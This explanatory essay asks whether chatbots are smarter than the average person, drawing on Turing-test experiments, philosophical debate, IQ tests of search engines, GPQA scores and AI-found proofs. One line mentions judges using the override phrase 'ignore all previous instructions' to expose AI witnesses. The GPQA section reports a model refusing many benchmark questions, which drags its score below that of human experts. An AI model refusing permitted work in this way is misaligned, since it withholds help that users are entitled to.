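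Passing the Turing test means that judges couldn't tell the machine from a person, not that the machine is smarter than one. The judge doesn't decide which witness is more intelligent, and the human witness doesn't need above-average ability to come across as human. A machine can even fail by showing too much ability. In Turing's own sample dialogue, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers and gets the sum wrong, whereas an instant correct answer would reveal that the witness was a machine.

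Turing offered the imitation game as a replacement for the question "Can machines think?", not as a scale of intelligence. In a comment on the Daily Nous post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran points out that the word "intelligence" appears only once in Turing's paper after the title.

### GPT-4.5 against real people

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from the recruitment website Prolific. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations on a split screen. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and games could last up to five minutes. The analysis covers 1,023 games, with a median length of 8 messages and 4.2 minutes.

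The main models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with two versions of its instructions. The basic version told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human. It also supplied background such as recent news. The longer version added the persona of a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen had picked this persona after trying five sets of instructions and seven models. They also delayed the models' messages so that instant replies would not give them away.

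Two weaker opponents served as a check that the judges were paying attention: GPT-4o with the basic instructions, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that uses simple rules instead of a language model.

| Machine witness | Undergraduates picked it as human | Prolific participants picked it as human | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
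| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 had the persona, judges picked it as the human in 73% of games. Its rate was statistically significantly above 50% among both the undergraduates and the Prolific participants. Without the persona, both leading models clearly failed with the undergraduates, while the Prolific participants' choices were close enough to 50% that chance could explain the difference.

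Five minutes is a short time to judge anybody, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with 15-minute conversations and 205 new Prolific participants. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Even with the extra time, judges picked GPT-5 with the persona as human in 59% of its games, and LLaMa-3.1 with the persona in 56%. ELIZA's rate fell to 17%.

These percentages make little sense as measurements of intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge with or without the persona, yet its success rate halved when the persona was removed. GPT-4o can write an essay or solve an equation and ELIZA can do neither, but their success rates were about the same. Many of the judges who chose ELIZA as the human did so because it didn't fit their idea of an AI system. One explained, "I don't think AI would be so rude".

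Expectations also explain how a machine could seem more human than people do. According to Jones and Bergen, the judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines behave. A real person who behaves unusually can therefore lose to a machine that behaves as the judge expects a person to. The human witnesses had no instructions to play a shy 19-year-old, and they might have done better with them.

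### What the judges asked

Small talk was the most common approach and occurred in 61% of games. In 50%, the judge asked about opinions, feelings, humor or experiences, and in 19% the judge asked whether the witness was human. Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, so in most games the judge didn't test how well the witness could reason.

The judges' explanations for their choices show the same pattern. They mentioned style, such as a typo or a turn of phrase, in 27% of cases and the flow of the conversation in 23%. Choices based on a witness's ignorance were among the most accurate, so knowledge was a disadvantage for the machine. One judge correctly identified a person because "They didn't know something that any AI should know." Bergen explains in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that the models won by making humanlike mistakes, not by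 displaying what they knew. Showing that a chatbot is smarter than the average person requires nearly the opposite kind of evidence.

Jones and Bergen conclude that the game is better understood as a test of "humanlikeness" than as a direct test of intelligence. But they argue that the models couldn't have won through superficial style alone, because each game compares a machine directly with a real person, and the machine has to seem more human than that person. That seems too strong. A direct comparison does make the test harder, but a judge who decides by slang and typos will still choose the witness whose slang and typos are more convincing.

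The result is still good evidence that these models can keep up a casual written conversation for 5 to 15 minutes at least as convincingly as a stranger can, which takes some skill with language and social cues. More demanding judges might have caught them more often. Judges were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a known trick like "ignore all previous instructions", though few did either. The undergraduates asked more logic and math questions than the Prolific participants and were better judges, but they also did better with almost every other kind of question, so the logic questions may not be the reason.

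### The argument from behavior

Chen and colleagues make a much broader argument from behavior in a *Nature* comment published in February 2026. (One of the four, the linguist Leon Bergen, is not the Benjamin Bergen of the Turing test experiment.) They start from a common informal definition, that a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They argue that we infer general intelligence in other people by talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads. No single test is decisive, but the evidence accumulates. They then say, as quoted by Daily Nous, that "the same applies to artificial systems."

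Johnson summarizes three tiers of evidence. The first is ordinary literacy and adequate conversation, which is about what a Turing test requires. The second is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at a mathematics olympiad or solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues judged that the leading models of early 2026 had reached the first two. They consider it a double standard to ask more of a machine than of ordinary people, whom we credit with general intelligence without expecting anything like the second tier.

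They also don't require a system to be perfect, master every field, think the way humans do or surpass humanity. People often demand these things of AI but not of each other.

The argument is strong against anyone who dismisses all behavioral evidence from machines while relying on it for people. But it concerns whether a chatbot has general intelligence, not how much. A person with an IQ of 85 has general intelligence by this standard but is below average. Even if Chen and colleagues are right, somebody who says chatbots are smarter than the average person still has to compare the two.

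### A machine that looks everything up

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block used a thought experiment to argue that a machine could converse intelligently without being intelligent. He imagined a machine whose makers had written down every sensible conversation of a certain length. When a judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with exactly the exchange so far and prints the next line. It would pass any Turing test of that length, but it only looks up lines, so any intelligence in its answers belongs to the people who wrote them.

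A machine that looks up every reply in a table is impossible to build. Suppose a judge can choose among 1,000 sensible messages at each turn. The table needs 1,000 replies for the first turn, a million for the second and a billion for the third, because each reply depends on everything before it. By the thirtieth turn it needs 10^90 replies, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

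Tim Maudlin, a philosopher who raised the look-up table against Chen and colleagues on Daily Nous, replies that its size doesn't matter. The example is meant to show that correct answers don't logically guarantee intelligence, and for that the machine only has to be conceivable. He is right about this. He also says language models prove that an unintelligent system can give good answers without being bigger than the universe, but this assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question under dispute.

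Size does matter for deciding whether a particular chatbot resembles Block's machine. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) uses it to define what it means to know a subject. Let n be the size of the subject, such as the number of digits in an arithmetic problem. A system S knows the subject if

N(S, n) grows without limit while C(S) stays fixed,

where N is the number of independent outputs the system can produce and C is the size of the system itself. A table for adding two numbers below 100 needs 10,000 entries, and one for numbers below 1,000 needs a million. A child who has learned to carry digits can handle both with the same short method. By this definition the child knows addition and the table doesn't.

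A chatbot's model has a fixed size, so it can't store a reply to every possible conversation, as Block's machine does. But it might still not be reasoning. It could, for instance, be blending familiar examples, which would fail on problems far from anything in the training data. In the discussion under Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, several contributors argue that this is all language models do. Another replies that it is hard to say what counts as "between" familiar examples when the training data includes much of the internet, and points to experiments in which models picked up new patterns within a single conversation.

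### Knowing how it was made

Maudlin's other objection, which doesn't depend on an impossible machine, starts with an apple in a grocery store. He can tell at a glance that it grew on a tree, but if he learned that many people had spent years making things that look like fruit, a glance would no longer be enough. Similarly, he argues, knowing that engineers built language models to produce humanlike text rightly changes how strongly such text counts as evidence. On this view, treating the machine differently from a person isn't prejudice, because it takes all the available information into account.

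Probability theory supports this. The weight of a piece of behavior as evidence is a ratio:

chance of the behavior if the speaker is intelligent / chance of the behavior if the speaker is not

In an invented example, an intelligent speaker would manage a fluent half-hour conversation 90% of the time, while a human without general intelligence, and without help, might manage one time in a thousand. A fluent conversation would then be 900 times as likely from an intelligent human as from an unintelligent one (0.9 / 0.001). An unintelligent program trained on vast amounts of human conversation might manage it half the time, which reduces the ratio to 1.8 (0.9 / 0.5). After the same fluent conversation, somebody who started out undecided would be almost certain that the human was intelligent but only 64% confident that the program was.

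The same calculation also limits the objection. Suppose the chatbot gets a problem that wasn't in its training data, and that an intelligent system would solve such a problem nine times in ten and an unintelligent program one time in ten. Solving it gives a ratio of 9. Solving three unrelated problems of this kind gives 9 × 9 × 9 = 729, nearly as much as the conversation with the human. Knowing how chatbots are made makes fluency much weaker evidence of intelligence, but it weakens the evidence from solving new problems much less. Maudlin wouldn't accept this. He answered "No, of course not" when another commenter asked whether any performance, however good, could convince him by itself.

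The pharmacologist Alfredo Vannacci (2026) takes a related position in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*. He says that Chen and colleagues treat both people and models as black boxes, when only people are. We don't fully understand what produces human thought, but we know that language models work by statistically predicting the next piece of text. He argues that this mechanism is enough to explain their behavior, so there is no need to infer intelligence. To establish general intelligence in a machine, he would want behavior that its known mechanism can't fully explain.

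No machine could meet that condition, because everything a machine does follows from its mechanism. People would fail it too if neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, yet we would not conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent. "Predicts the next piece of text" describes what developers trained the model to do, not how it arrives at a correct proof or a sensible plan. According to Johnson, Leon Bergen says that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

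Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus also replied in *Nature*. In a longer version on Marcus's website, they argue that very different processes can produce similar behavior. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to distinguish photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs were new to them. Few would conclude that the pigeons could reason abstractly. They also mention Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy and used conversational tricks to fool non-expert judges.

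One study compared how people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often agreed. But when the information was limited or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models still gave confident ratings. A tester who looked only at clear cases would have missed this difference.

However, the researchers discovered the difference by observing behavior in cases where the two processes lead to different answers. That suggests testing behavior more widely and in harder cases rather than abandoning behavioral tests. Some of the limits the letter lists have also shifted since the spring. It says that models struggle with long chains of reasoning, but that claim is harder to defend now that METR has measured successes on tasks that take skilled people more than a day.

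### Bodies, goals and false statements

Chen and colleagues also respond to the objection that a mind without a body can't have general intelligence. They reply that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that the physicist Stephen Hawking's intelligence didn't depend on his ability to move. Will Conner, a commenter on Daily Nous, thinks this misses why people care about bodies, which is that bodies let a mind act, get feedback and adapt. Hawking also had a body and a lifetime of such experience. Another commenter, Daniel Story, thinks the article is inconsistent because it defines general intelligence by the tasks humans can do, but calls it a bias when critics include tasks that need movement.

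*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog reply, finds a similar confusion between "general intelligence" and the technical term AGI, and criticizes the question more than the answer. Publishing the list of tasks resolves this confusion for a practical test, since readers can see whether the list includes physical tasks.

Chen and colleagues concede that chatbots don't form independent goals, and compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. A contributor to Leiter Reports objects that real generality means handling open situations where nobody has set the task, so a general intelligence must be able to decide what is worth doing. On this view, a chatbot is a very versatile tool that its user directs. Another contributor replies that the lack of independent goals may be more a product decision than a technical limit, since companies want their systems to be predictable. Almost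 all the evidence in this debate, for people as well as machines, comes from tasks that somebody else set. An IQ test, for example, doesn't measure whether a person can choose worthwhile goals.

Chatbots make false statements, but people also misremember, fall for illusions and assert wrong things with confidence, so errors don't rule out intelligence. This doesn't show that the two kinds of errors are equally common or easy to spot. A commenter on Daily Nous says that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which of their answers are shaky, whereas a language model's errors are unpredictable. An experiment with people who read the models' answers shows that "unpredictable" is only half right.

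### The impression a chat leaves

Fluent chatbots can impress even experts. The Yale Review quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, a pioneer of neural networks, who wrote in 2023 that it was "as if a space alien suddenly appeared" and could communicate with us. *AI and its consequences for the written word* explains part of this reaction with a saying by the Swedish poet Esaias Tegnér, that what is dimly said is dimly thought. Readers of chatbots reverse the saying and assume that what is clearly said is clearly thought, which doesn't follow.

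People also generalize from one answer to others. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar, whom you would expect to be good at constructing sentences too. Such guesses are riskier with a chatbot because its abilities are more uneven than a person's. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), superhuman insight and errors that few humans would make can occur even within one subject, so a brilliant answer about contract law is a weak reason to trust the next one.

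*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well 301 US participants could tell good answers from bad ones. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either multiple-choice items from MMLU, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2, or trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range from easy to hard for each model, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

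The researchers could read out the probability that a language model assigned to each possible answer, and these probabilities partly predicted which answers were correct. When one correct and one incorrect answer were picked at random, the correct one had the higher probability in 75% to 78% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants' estimates, based on the text of the answers, were higher for the correct one in only 59% to 60% of pairs.

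In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations of different lengths. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, and short ones had a median of 34. The shortest kind, with a median of 9 words, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The model wrote the explanation after choosing its answer, so extra length couldn't make the answer more accurate.

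Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and more confident in short ones than in bare answers. The evidence for both differences was strong. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence more than short ones as if they made no difference, and more than 100 times as likely when short explanations were compared with bare answers. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong. The correct answer got the higher estimate in 54% of pairs with long explanations and 57% of pairs with bare answers, a difference that could be due to chance.

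On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Most of them knew too little about the subjects to check the model's answers, like someone who asks a chatbot about an illness or a tax rule.

The models in this study are old, and current ones get far more of these questions right, so a trusting reader would now be wrong less often. Participants also couldn't ask follow-up questions. But the effect of length concerns how people read, so there is no obvious reason for it to have disappeared. Steyvers and colleagues found a partial remedy. When they kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's internal probability, with "I am not sure" for low values and "I am sure" for high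 ones, people's estimates became more accurate.

### Questions that test something

A conversation can provide better evidence if the questioner plans it. One advantage over a fixed test is that the questioner can immediately follow up on a weak answer. The following checks cover what casual chat usually leaves out.

- **Reasoning on a new problem.** Invent a small game or a made-up set of family terms, explain the rules, and ask for a move or a relationship. Work out the correct answer beforehand. A problem invented that morning can't be in the training data.
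- **Whether a method survives a change.** Ask the problem again with different numbers, an irrelevant detail or one rule reversed. If the answer to the original was right only because it was familiar, the altered version is likely to go wrong.
- **Knowledge, as opposed to plausible text.** Ask for specific facts and check each one in a reliable source before forming an opinion of the answer. A long and well-organized reply needs as much checking as a short one.
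- **Admitting ignorance.** Ask about a book or a battle that doesn't exist. A good answer will say that there seems to be no such thing.
- **Handling a false belief.** Mention something untrue as your own opinion and see what the chatbot does with it. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion* reports that in a study of 24 models, all of them had systematic trouble with false statements that began "I believe that".
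- **Memory and consistency.** Give an instruction at the start, such as a food the user can't eat, and return to it twenty messages later with a request for a recipe. On MultiChallenge, a test of long conversations that a contributor to Leiter Reports cites, the best of the models first tested scored only 41.4%, although they had nearly perfect scores on older conversation tests. Newer models have since taken it, so the figure is a reason to check and not a current result.
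- **Holding a correct position.** Object to an answer you know is right, without giving a reason. A chatbot that immediately apologizes and changes its answer wasn't relying on its own reasoning.

The questioner should write down the questions and the scoring rule in advance, because a charming reply makes it tempting to count a near miss as correct. A score based on only a few questions also depends heavily on chance. If a chatbot gets 8 out of 10 right, its true success rate on such questions could plausibly be from about 44% to 97%. With 80 out of 100, the range narrows to about 71% to 87%.

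## Using search engines, calculators and libraries as a check

Much of what impresses people about a chatbot is its knowledge and speed, but older tools have both. A search engine finds the capital of Burkina Faso in under a second, and a calculator multiplies two six-digit numbers just as quickly, yet hardly anyone thinks this makes them smarter than a person. Comparing a chatbot with these tools as well as with people shows how much of its lead over the average person the tools could match.

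### The argument from tools

The argument has three steps:

1. A search engine gives access to more facts than any person knows, and a calculator does sums faster than any person can.
2. Few people would call either of them smarter than a person.
3. Therefore, knowing more or being faster doesn't by itself make something smarter than a person.

People often assume, without saying so, that whatever knows more than they do is smarter than they are. If that were correct, search engines would have become smarter than people decades ago. This argument removes one reason to believe that chatbots are smarter than the average person, but they may still be smarter for other reasons.

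A critic of the first step could object that a search engine doesn't know anything. It leads the user to pages that people wrote, whereas a chatbot with web search turned off answers from what it learned in training. This difference makes the search engine a weaker example than the calculator, which works out its own answers. But the difference is mostly about where the facts are stored. A pocket device that stored an encyclopedia and found the right sentence in it would need no web pages, and few people would call it smart either.

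The second step relies on how people talk, which may be inconsistent. Freethink's *Why ChatGPT feels more “intelligent” than Google Search* points out that the search bar translates between 133 languages, does instant arithmetic and knows a good route between almost any two places, which no co-worker can match. It suggests that nobody calls the search bar intelligent because its answers visibly come from human sources, because intelligence means drawing inferences and acting on them rather than recalling facts, and because a search bar feels like a portal while a chatbot feels like a personality.

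Only the first two reasons have anything to do with intelligence. Google could rewrite its search results as friendly first-person sentences without making the search engine any smarter. If Freethink is right about the third reason, part of the difference in how people judge the two products comes from their design.

Some people may reject the second step and say that a calculator is smarter than we are at arithmetic. This view is consistent, but it uses "smarter" to mean only "better at this task". In that sense, calling a chatbot smarter than a person is no more remarkable than saying the same of a pocket calculator.

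Defenders of chatbots have a better reply to the third step. A calculator only does sums, while a chatbot also writes letters, explains contracts and repairs computer programs, so there is much broader evidence for its intelligence than for any single tool's. This defeats the comparison with a calculator, but it is a weaker reply to a comparison with a phone. A phone with a search engine, a calculator, a translator, a map and a chess program outperforms its owner at many tasks, and we still don't call it smarter than its owner.

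Someone using a calculator to find out whether a loan is affordable has to recognize that the calculator can help, decide which numbers to enter, and notice when the result is absurd. A chatbot can do much of that work, which is a better reason to call it smart than the number of things it can do. The most useful evidence therefore comes from tasks on which people do worse than the chatbot even when they can use search engines, calculators and libraries.

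### IQ scores for search engines

One research team gave search engines and people the same intelligence test. Liu and Shi (2015), in *Quantitative Analysis of Whether Machine Intelligence Can Surpass Human Intelligence*, report results from 2014 for 50 search engines and 150 people, with 50 people each aged 6, 12 and 18. The test has 15 sub-tests, and the total is a weighted sum:

IQ = F₁W₁ + F₂W₂ + … + F₁₅W₁₅

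F is the score on a sub-test, from 0 to 100, and W is its weight. The weights add up to 100%. The result is called an IQ, but it is a share of the available points and not a position within a normed population, as an IQ usually is.

The sub-tests fall into four groups. This table shows how many points each group contributed to the totals.

| Ability | Sub-tests | Maximum | Google | Age 6 | Age 12 | Age 18 |
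|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking in a question as text, sound or a picture | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Knowledge (facts, translation, sums, putting things in order) | 4 | 20 | 13.5 | 5.5 | 10.5 | 17 |
| New ideas (analogies, stories, guesses, odd one out, finding rules) | 5 | 60 | 0 | 30 | 54 | 60 |
| Giving an answer as text, sound or a picture | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 15 | 100 | 26.5 | 55.5 | 84.5 | 97 |

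Google had the highest total score of the 50 search engines, and that was less than half the six-year-olds' score. But on the four general-knowledge questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system, Google scored as high as the eighteen-year-olds and three times as high as the younger groups, including the twelve-year-olds.

All 50 search engines scored zero on all five sub-tests for new ideas. These asked, for example, for a story containing a sky, a rainbow, a panda, a mountain and a hunter, or for the likely weather if most people in the street are carrying umbrellas. An engine could find existing pages but not write new ones, and it got points only if the correct answer was in its first search result within three minutes.

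How far Google falls behind the children depends on the weights. Liu and Shi asked 20 psychologists to help set them, and new ideas received three times as much weight as knowledge. If the two weights were swapped, Google would score 53.5 and the six-year-olds 46.5. Google would move ahead if knowledge counted for more than about 52% of the total. The test results can't show which weights are right, so "less than half as intelligent as a six-year-old" partly reflects the psychologists' priorities. Google's zero for new ideas is more informative because it doesn't depend on the weights.

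The label "new ideas" also overstates how much originality the test requires. Picking the odd one out of a snake, a tree, a tiger, a dog and a rabbit takes some reasoning but no originality. Only the story sub-test consists entirely of making something up. The human scores are rough too. They are all multiples of 25, which would be unlikely if they were averages over 50 people, so they probably describe a typical member of each group.

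Google did much better two years later, scoring 47.28 points in 2016, compared with 32.92 for the Chinese search engine Baidu and 23.94 for Apple's voice assistant Siri. Liu, Shi and Liu (2017), who report these scores in *Intelligence Quotient and Intelligence Grade of Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that these systems still lagged behind a six-year-old, but the six-year-olds' score of 55.5 dates from 2014. Under the 2014 rules, every total was a multiple of 0.25, so a score of 47.28 was impossible. The team must have changed the questions, weights or scoring in between, which makes the 8-point gap between Google and the six-year-olds hard to interpret.

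*Three IQs of AI Systems and their Testing Methods* (Liu, Shi and Liu, 2017) changed the test again. It added abilities such as recognizing emotions, telling friends from enemies, disguising one's intentions and moving to a given place, and it gave no weights for the new list. A search engine can't move to a given place, so including movement would lower its score even if the search engine stayed the same. The paper also proposes separate scores for how well a product serves people and for how much service it gives for its price. Separate scores would help in the debate about chatbots, because people who find a program extremely useful often conclude that it must be intelligent.

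A current chatbot that accepts speech and images would probably get nearly full marks on the 2014 questions. It can write the panda story and explain the umbrellas, and every search engine got zero on those sub-tests. This is evidence against the view that a chatbot is only a better search engine. But most adults would also get nearly full marks, as the eighteen-year-olds did, so the test is too easy to show whether a chatbot is smarter than they are.

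### Questions that a web search doesn't answer

A harder test is GPQA, short for "Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A". David Rein and colleagues created it to contain science questions that skilled people from outside the field can't answer even with a web search. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, experts with a PhD answered 65% of the questions correctly, while skilled non-experts with web access answered 34%.

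GPQA questions have four options, like those in MMLU. With the same correction for guessing, the non-experts knew about 12% of the answers and the experts about 53%. Both groups could read, reason and take a test, so most of the difference presumably comes from years of study in the subject. A search engine was a poor substitute for that study.

Leading models now do far better than either group. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the Diamond version, a set of 198 especially hard questions. Its lead of 62 points over the people who could search is approximate, because the human figures seem to come from a wider set of GPQA questions, but the lead is much too large for that difference to explain. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, a results page from another testing firm, lists the test as archived because scores are now so high. By September 2026 the three best models there all scored between 94% and 96%,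 and the firm had stopped running the test on new releases.

On these questions, a chatbot's lead over the average person doesn't come from facts that anyone could look up. The people who searched were skilled, and most adults would probably have done no better. This is the best reply to the claim that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find.

This comparison still doesn't measure general intelligence. Training a model on enormous amounts of scientific text is more like giving it the experts' education than the non-experts' web access, and an expert who beats a skilled outsider on chemistry questions isn't necessarily smarter. The questions have also been public for years, so some models may have been trained on them. To find out whether the models reason better than the experts, a tester would need new questions on material unfamiliar to both.

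A model's GPQA score can also fall because the model refuses to answer questions. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as wrong answers, the score was 55.56%, below that of the human experts, and the model dropped from second place to 94th. The lower score is therefore a poor measure of how much chemistry the model knows.

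### Measuring how much of a lead search removes

GPQA includes one group of people who could use the web. A tester can add such a group to almost any test:

1. Fix the questions, the scoring rule and the time limit.
2. Draw a sample of adults and divide it at random into two groups. One group answers from memory, and the other may use a search engine. Turn off any answers that the search engine writes with AI, or the second group will partly be repeating a chatbot.
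3. Give the same questions to the chatbot.
4. Compare the chatbot with both groups.

Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right, while people typically get 45 from memory and 70 with a search engine. Letting people search cuts the chatbot's lead by 25 points, from 45 (90 − 45) to 20 (90 − 70).

The chatbot scored twice as high as people, but more than half of that lead disappears when people can use a free tool that most of them already have. The remaining 20-point lead is the relevant figure for someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or look something up.

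The 25 points still matter. Search brought people closer to the chatbot on these questions, but this doesn't show that the chatbot looked up its own answers. Knowledge is also useful even when other people can find it. A doctor who knows the signs of a stroke will act sooner than a visitor who has to search for them. If the claim is only that chatbots know more facts than the average person, the comparison without search is the right one, and the 45 points support the claim.

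The chatbot still led by 20 points over people who had a search engine and a fixed amount of time. The chatbot may have reasoned better, but it may also have known which facts mattered while people typed in the wrong search terms, and it can read a long document in seconds. People may have trusted a bad page or given up because nobody paid them to continue. If a second group with twice as much time scored 80, half of the remaining lead would have been due to speed.

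Sorting the questions by type narrows the possibilities. Suppose 60 of the 100 questions ask for facts and the other 40 require working out an answer from information on the page.

| | Fact questions (60) | Reasoning questions (40) | All (100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 58 | 32 | 90 |
| People with search | 44 | 26 | 70 |
| People without search | 20 | 25 | 45 |
| Chatbot's lead over people without search | 38 | 7 | 45 |
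| Chatbot's lead over people with search | 14 | 6 | 20 |

Search hardly helped people with the reasoning questions, as expected, because everything they needed was already on the page. The chatbot's lead on those questions accounts for 6 of the 20 remaining points, and the other 14 come from facts that people failed to find. Only 6 of the original 45 points are therefore evidence that the chatbot reasons better than people.

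The same method works for other tools. If a test consists of long multiplication, a group with calculators will probably match the chatbot. On a translation test, the extra group could use a translation program. A tester can also enter each question into the search engine, as Liu and Shi did, and score the first result. Correct answers to questions that the search engine can answer without human help are poor evidence of intelligence.

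Many chatbots now search the web themselves, so a person with a search engine may be compared with a chatbot that has one too. Some tests include search deliberately. In GDPval-AA, the benchmark of workplace tasks, Artificial Analysis gives the models web browsing. Suppose the chatbot in the example scored 90 with web search on and would score only 80 without it. Its 45-point lead would then be over people who could not search. The lead is 35 points when neither can search and 20 when both can.

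### Libraries and librarians

Some researchers think it is a mistake to compare a chatbot's intelligence with a person's. They see a language model as a cultural technology, like writing, the printing press or the library, which lets people use what others have learned. A good library contains more knowledge than any of its readers, but people don't ask whether it is smarter than they are.

The psychologist Alison Gopnik developed this view and defended it again in 2025 with Henry Farrell, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans. On this view, a chatbot can know so much because the knowledge belongs to the millions of people who wrote the training data.

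Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, examine whether language models could be like libraries, which pass on what people wrote, rather than librarians, who are agents with beliefs, desires and intentions. They call the library view "bibliotechnism" and begin with an obvious problem for it. Language models produce sentences that nobody has written before, unlike photocopiers and printing presses, which reproduce existing ones. If the model has no mind, it is not clear where the meaning of a new sentence comes from.

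They answer that even new sentences can get their meaning from old ones. They imagine a simple program that replaces every name in a sentence with another name from its data. Given "Shakespeare was born in 1564", it might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564". The new sentence is false, and perhaps nobody has ever thought it, but it means something. Its words and grammar come from people, and the program preserves them without understanding anything. A program that picked words at random would print a sensible sentence only by accident.

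Language models are far more complicated than the name-swapping program, but Lederman and Mahowald think the same explanation covers most of the text these models produce. Models produce intelligible text when trained on it, and would produce gibberish if trained on gibberish. So new wording alone doesn't show that a chatbot is more than a library.

New names are harder to explain. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, invent an unrelated name for them and state true facts without revealing who it was. The model described "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, belonged to the Committee of Public Safety and was executed. The description fits Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name can't have got its meaning from the training data.

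The simplest explanation is that the model intended the name to stand for Robespierre. According to the philosophical view called interpretationism, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if assuming it has them explains its behavior well. If that view is right, the invented name is evidence that the model, like a librarian, has intentions.

Defenders of the library view can reply that the name "Marion Starlight" could get its meaning from the people who built the model, the people who rated its answers during training, the user who wrote the instructions or the reader who works out who "Marion Starlight" is. Lederman and Mahowald consider the last option the most promising, although they see difficulties with it. Many philosophers also reject interpretationism. Someone who thinks that intentions require conscious experience, for instance, won't accept that a model has intentions just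 because attributing them to it conveniently explains its behavior.

The result matters less for the claim about the average person than it may seem. Lederman and Mahowald say their argument doesn't imply that human-level intelligence is close. Having intentions doesn't make someone smart, and a librarian can be less smart than the average person. If models are like librarians, it makes sense to ask how smart they are, but we still have to measure it.

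### An answer that no library held

One practical way to test the comparison between a chatbot and a library is to ask a question that nobody has answered, since a library can't answer it. In August 2026 a Claude model combined published papers to obtain a new result about the Riemann zeta function, an important object in number theory. A library could have supplied the papers but not the result. Anthropic says the model was skeptical of its finding at first and reached the result after some encouraging prompts, so people contributed at least some persistence.

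A result from December 2026 is a much clearer case. It settles the invariant subspace problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades. The problem concerns spaces with infinitely many dimensions, such as the set of all infinite lists of real or complex numbers whose squared absolute values add up to a finite total. An operator is a rule T that turns each list into another list, respects addition and scaling, and stretches no list by more than some fixed factor.

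A subspace M is invariant if T never moves anything out of it:

if x is in M, then T(x) is in M

If T doubles the first number in every list and leaves the rest alone, then the lists that begin with zero form an invariant subspace, because T turns each of them into a list that begins with zero. The whole space and the list of zeros alone are always invariant, so neither counts. In a complex space with at least two but finitely many dimensions, every such rule has another invariant subspace. The question was whether this is also true in infinitely many dimensions, for what mathematicians call a separable Hilbert space.

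The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. An internal Claude model found an operator whose only invariant subspaces are the two trivial ones, and Anthropic published the five-page proof on December 2. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the computer-checkable version. Three different proof checkers accepted it, and the auditors confirmed that the formal statement matches the original problem.

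No search could have found this answer. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), a Spanish mathematics blog article, recounts that Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen announced a proof of the opposite answer in 2013 and withdrew it after a gap was found. In 2023 two papers again claimed that every such operator has an invariant subspace. Even a perfect librarian could have reported only that the problem was open and pointed to these recent papers, whose conclusion was wrong.

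On November 5, nine days before it found the proof, Claude read a construction from a result that OpenAI had obtained in October on a related but easier problem. OpenAI built its operator from separate blocks, whereas Claude's proof links copies of one block through small disturbances. Human mathematicians also adapt methods from each other's papers. If recombining known methods makes Claude a library, then they are libraries too, and the analogy no longer separates machines from people.

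The result also counts as innovation under the definition in *A Study on Artificial Intelligence IQ and Standard Intelligent Model* (Liu and Shi, 2015), which requires producing knowledge that is neither in the system's own store nor in the store that everyone shares. The counterexample was in neither store until November 14. Liu and Shi placed humans in a class that innovates, and computers and the whole internet in a class that never does.

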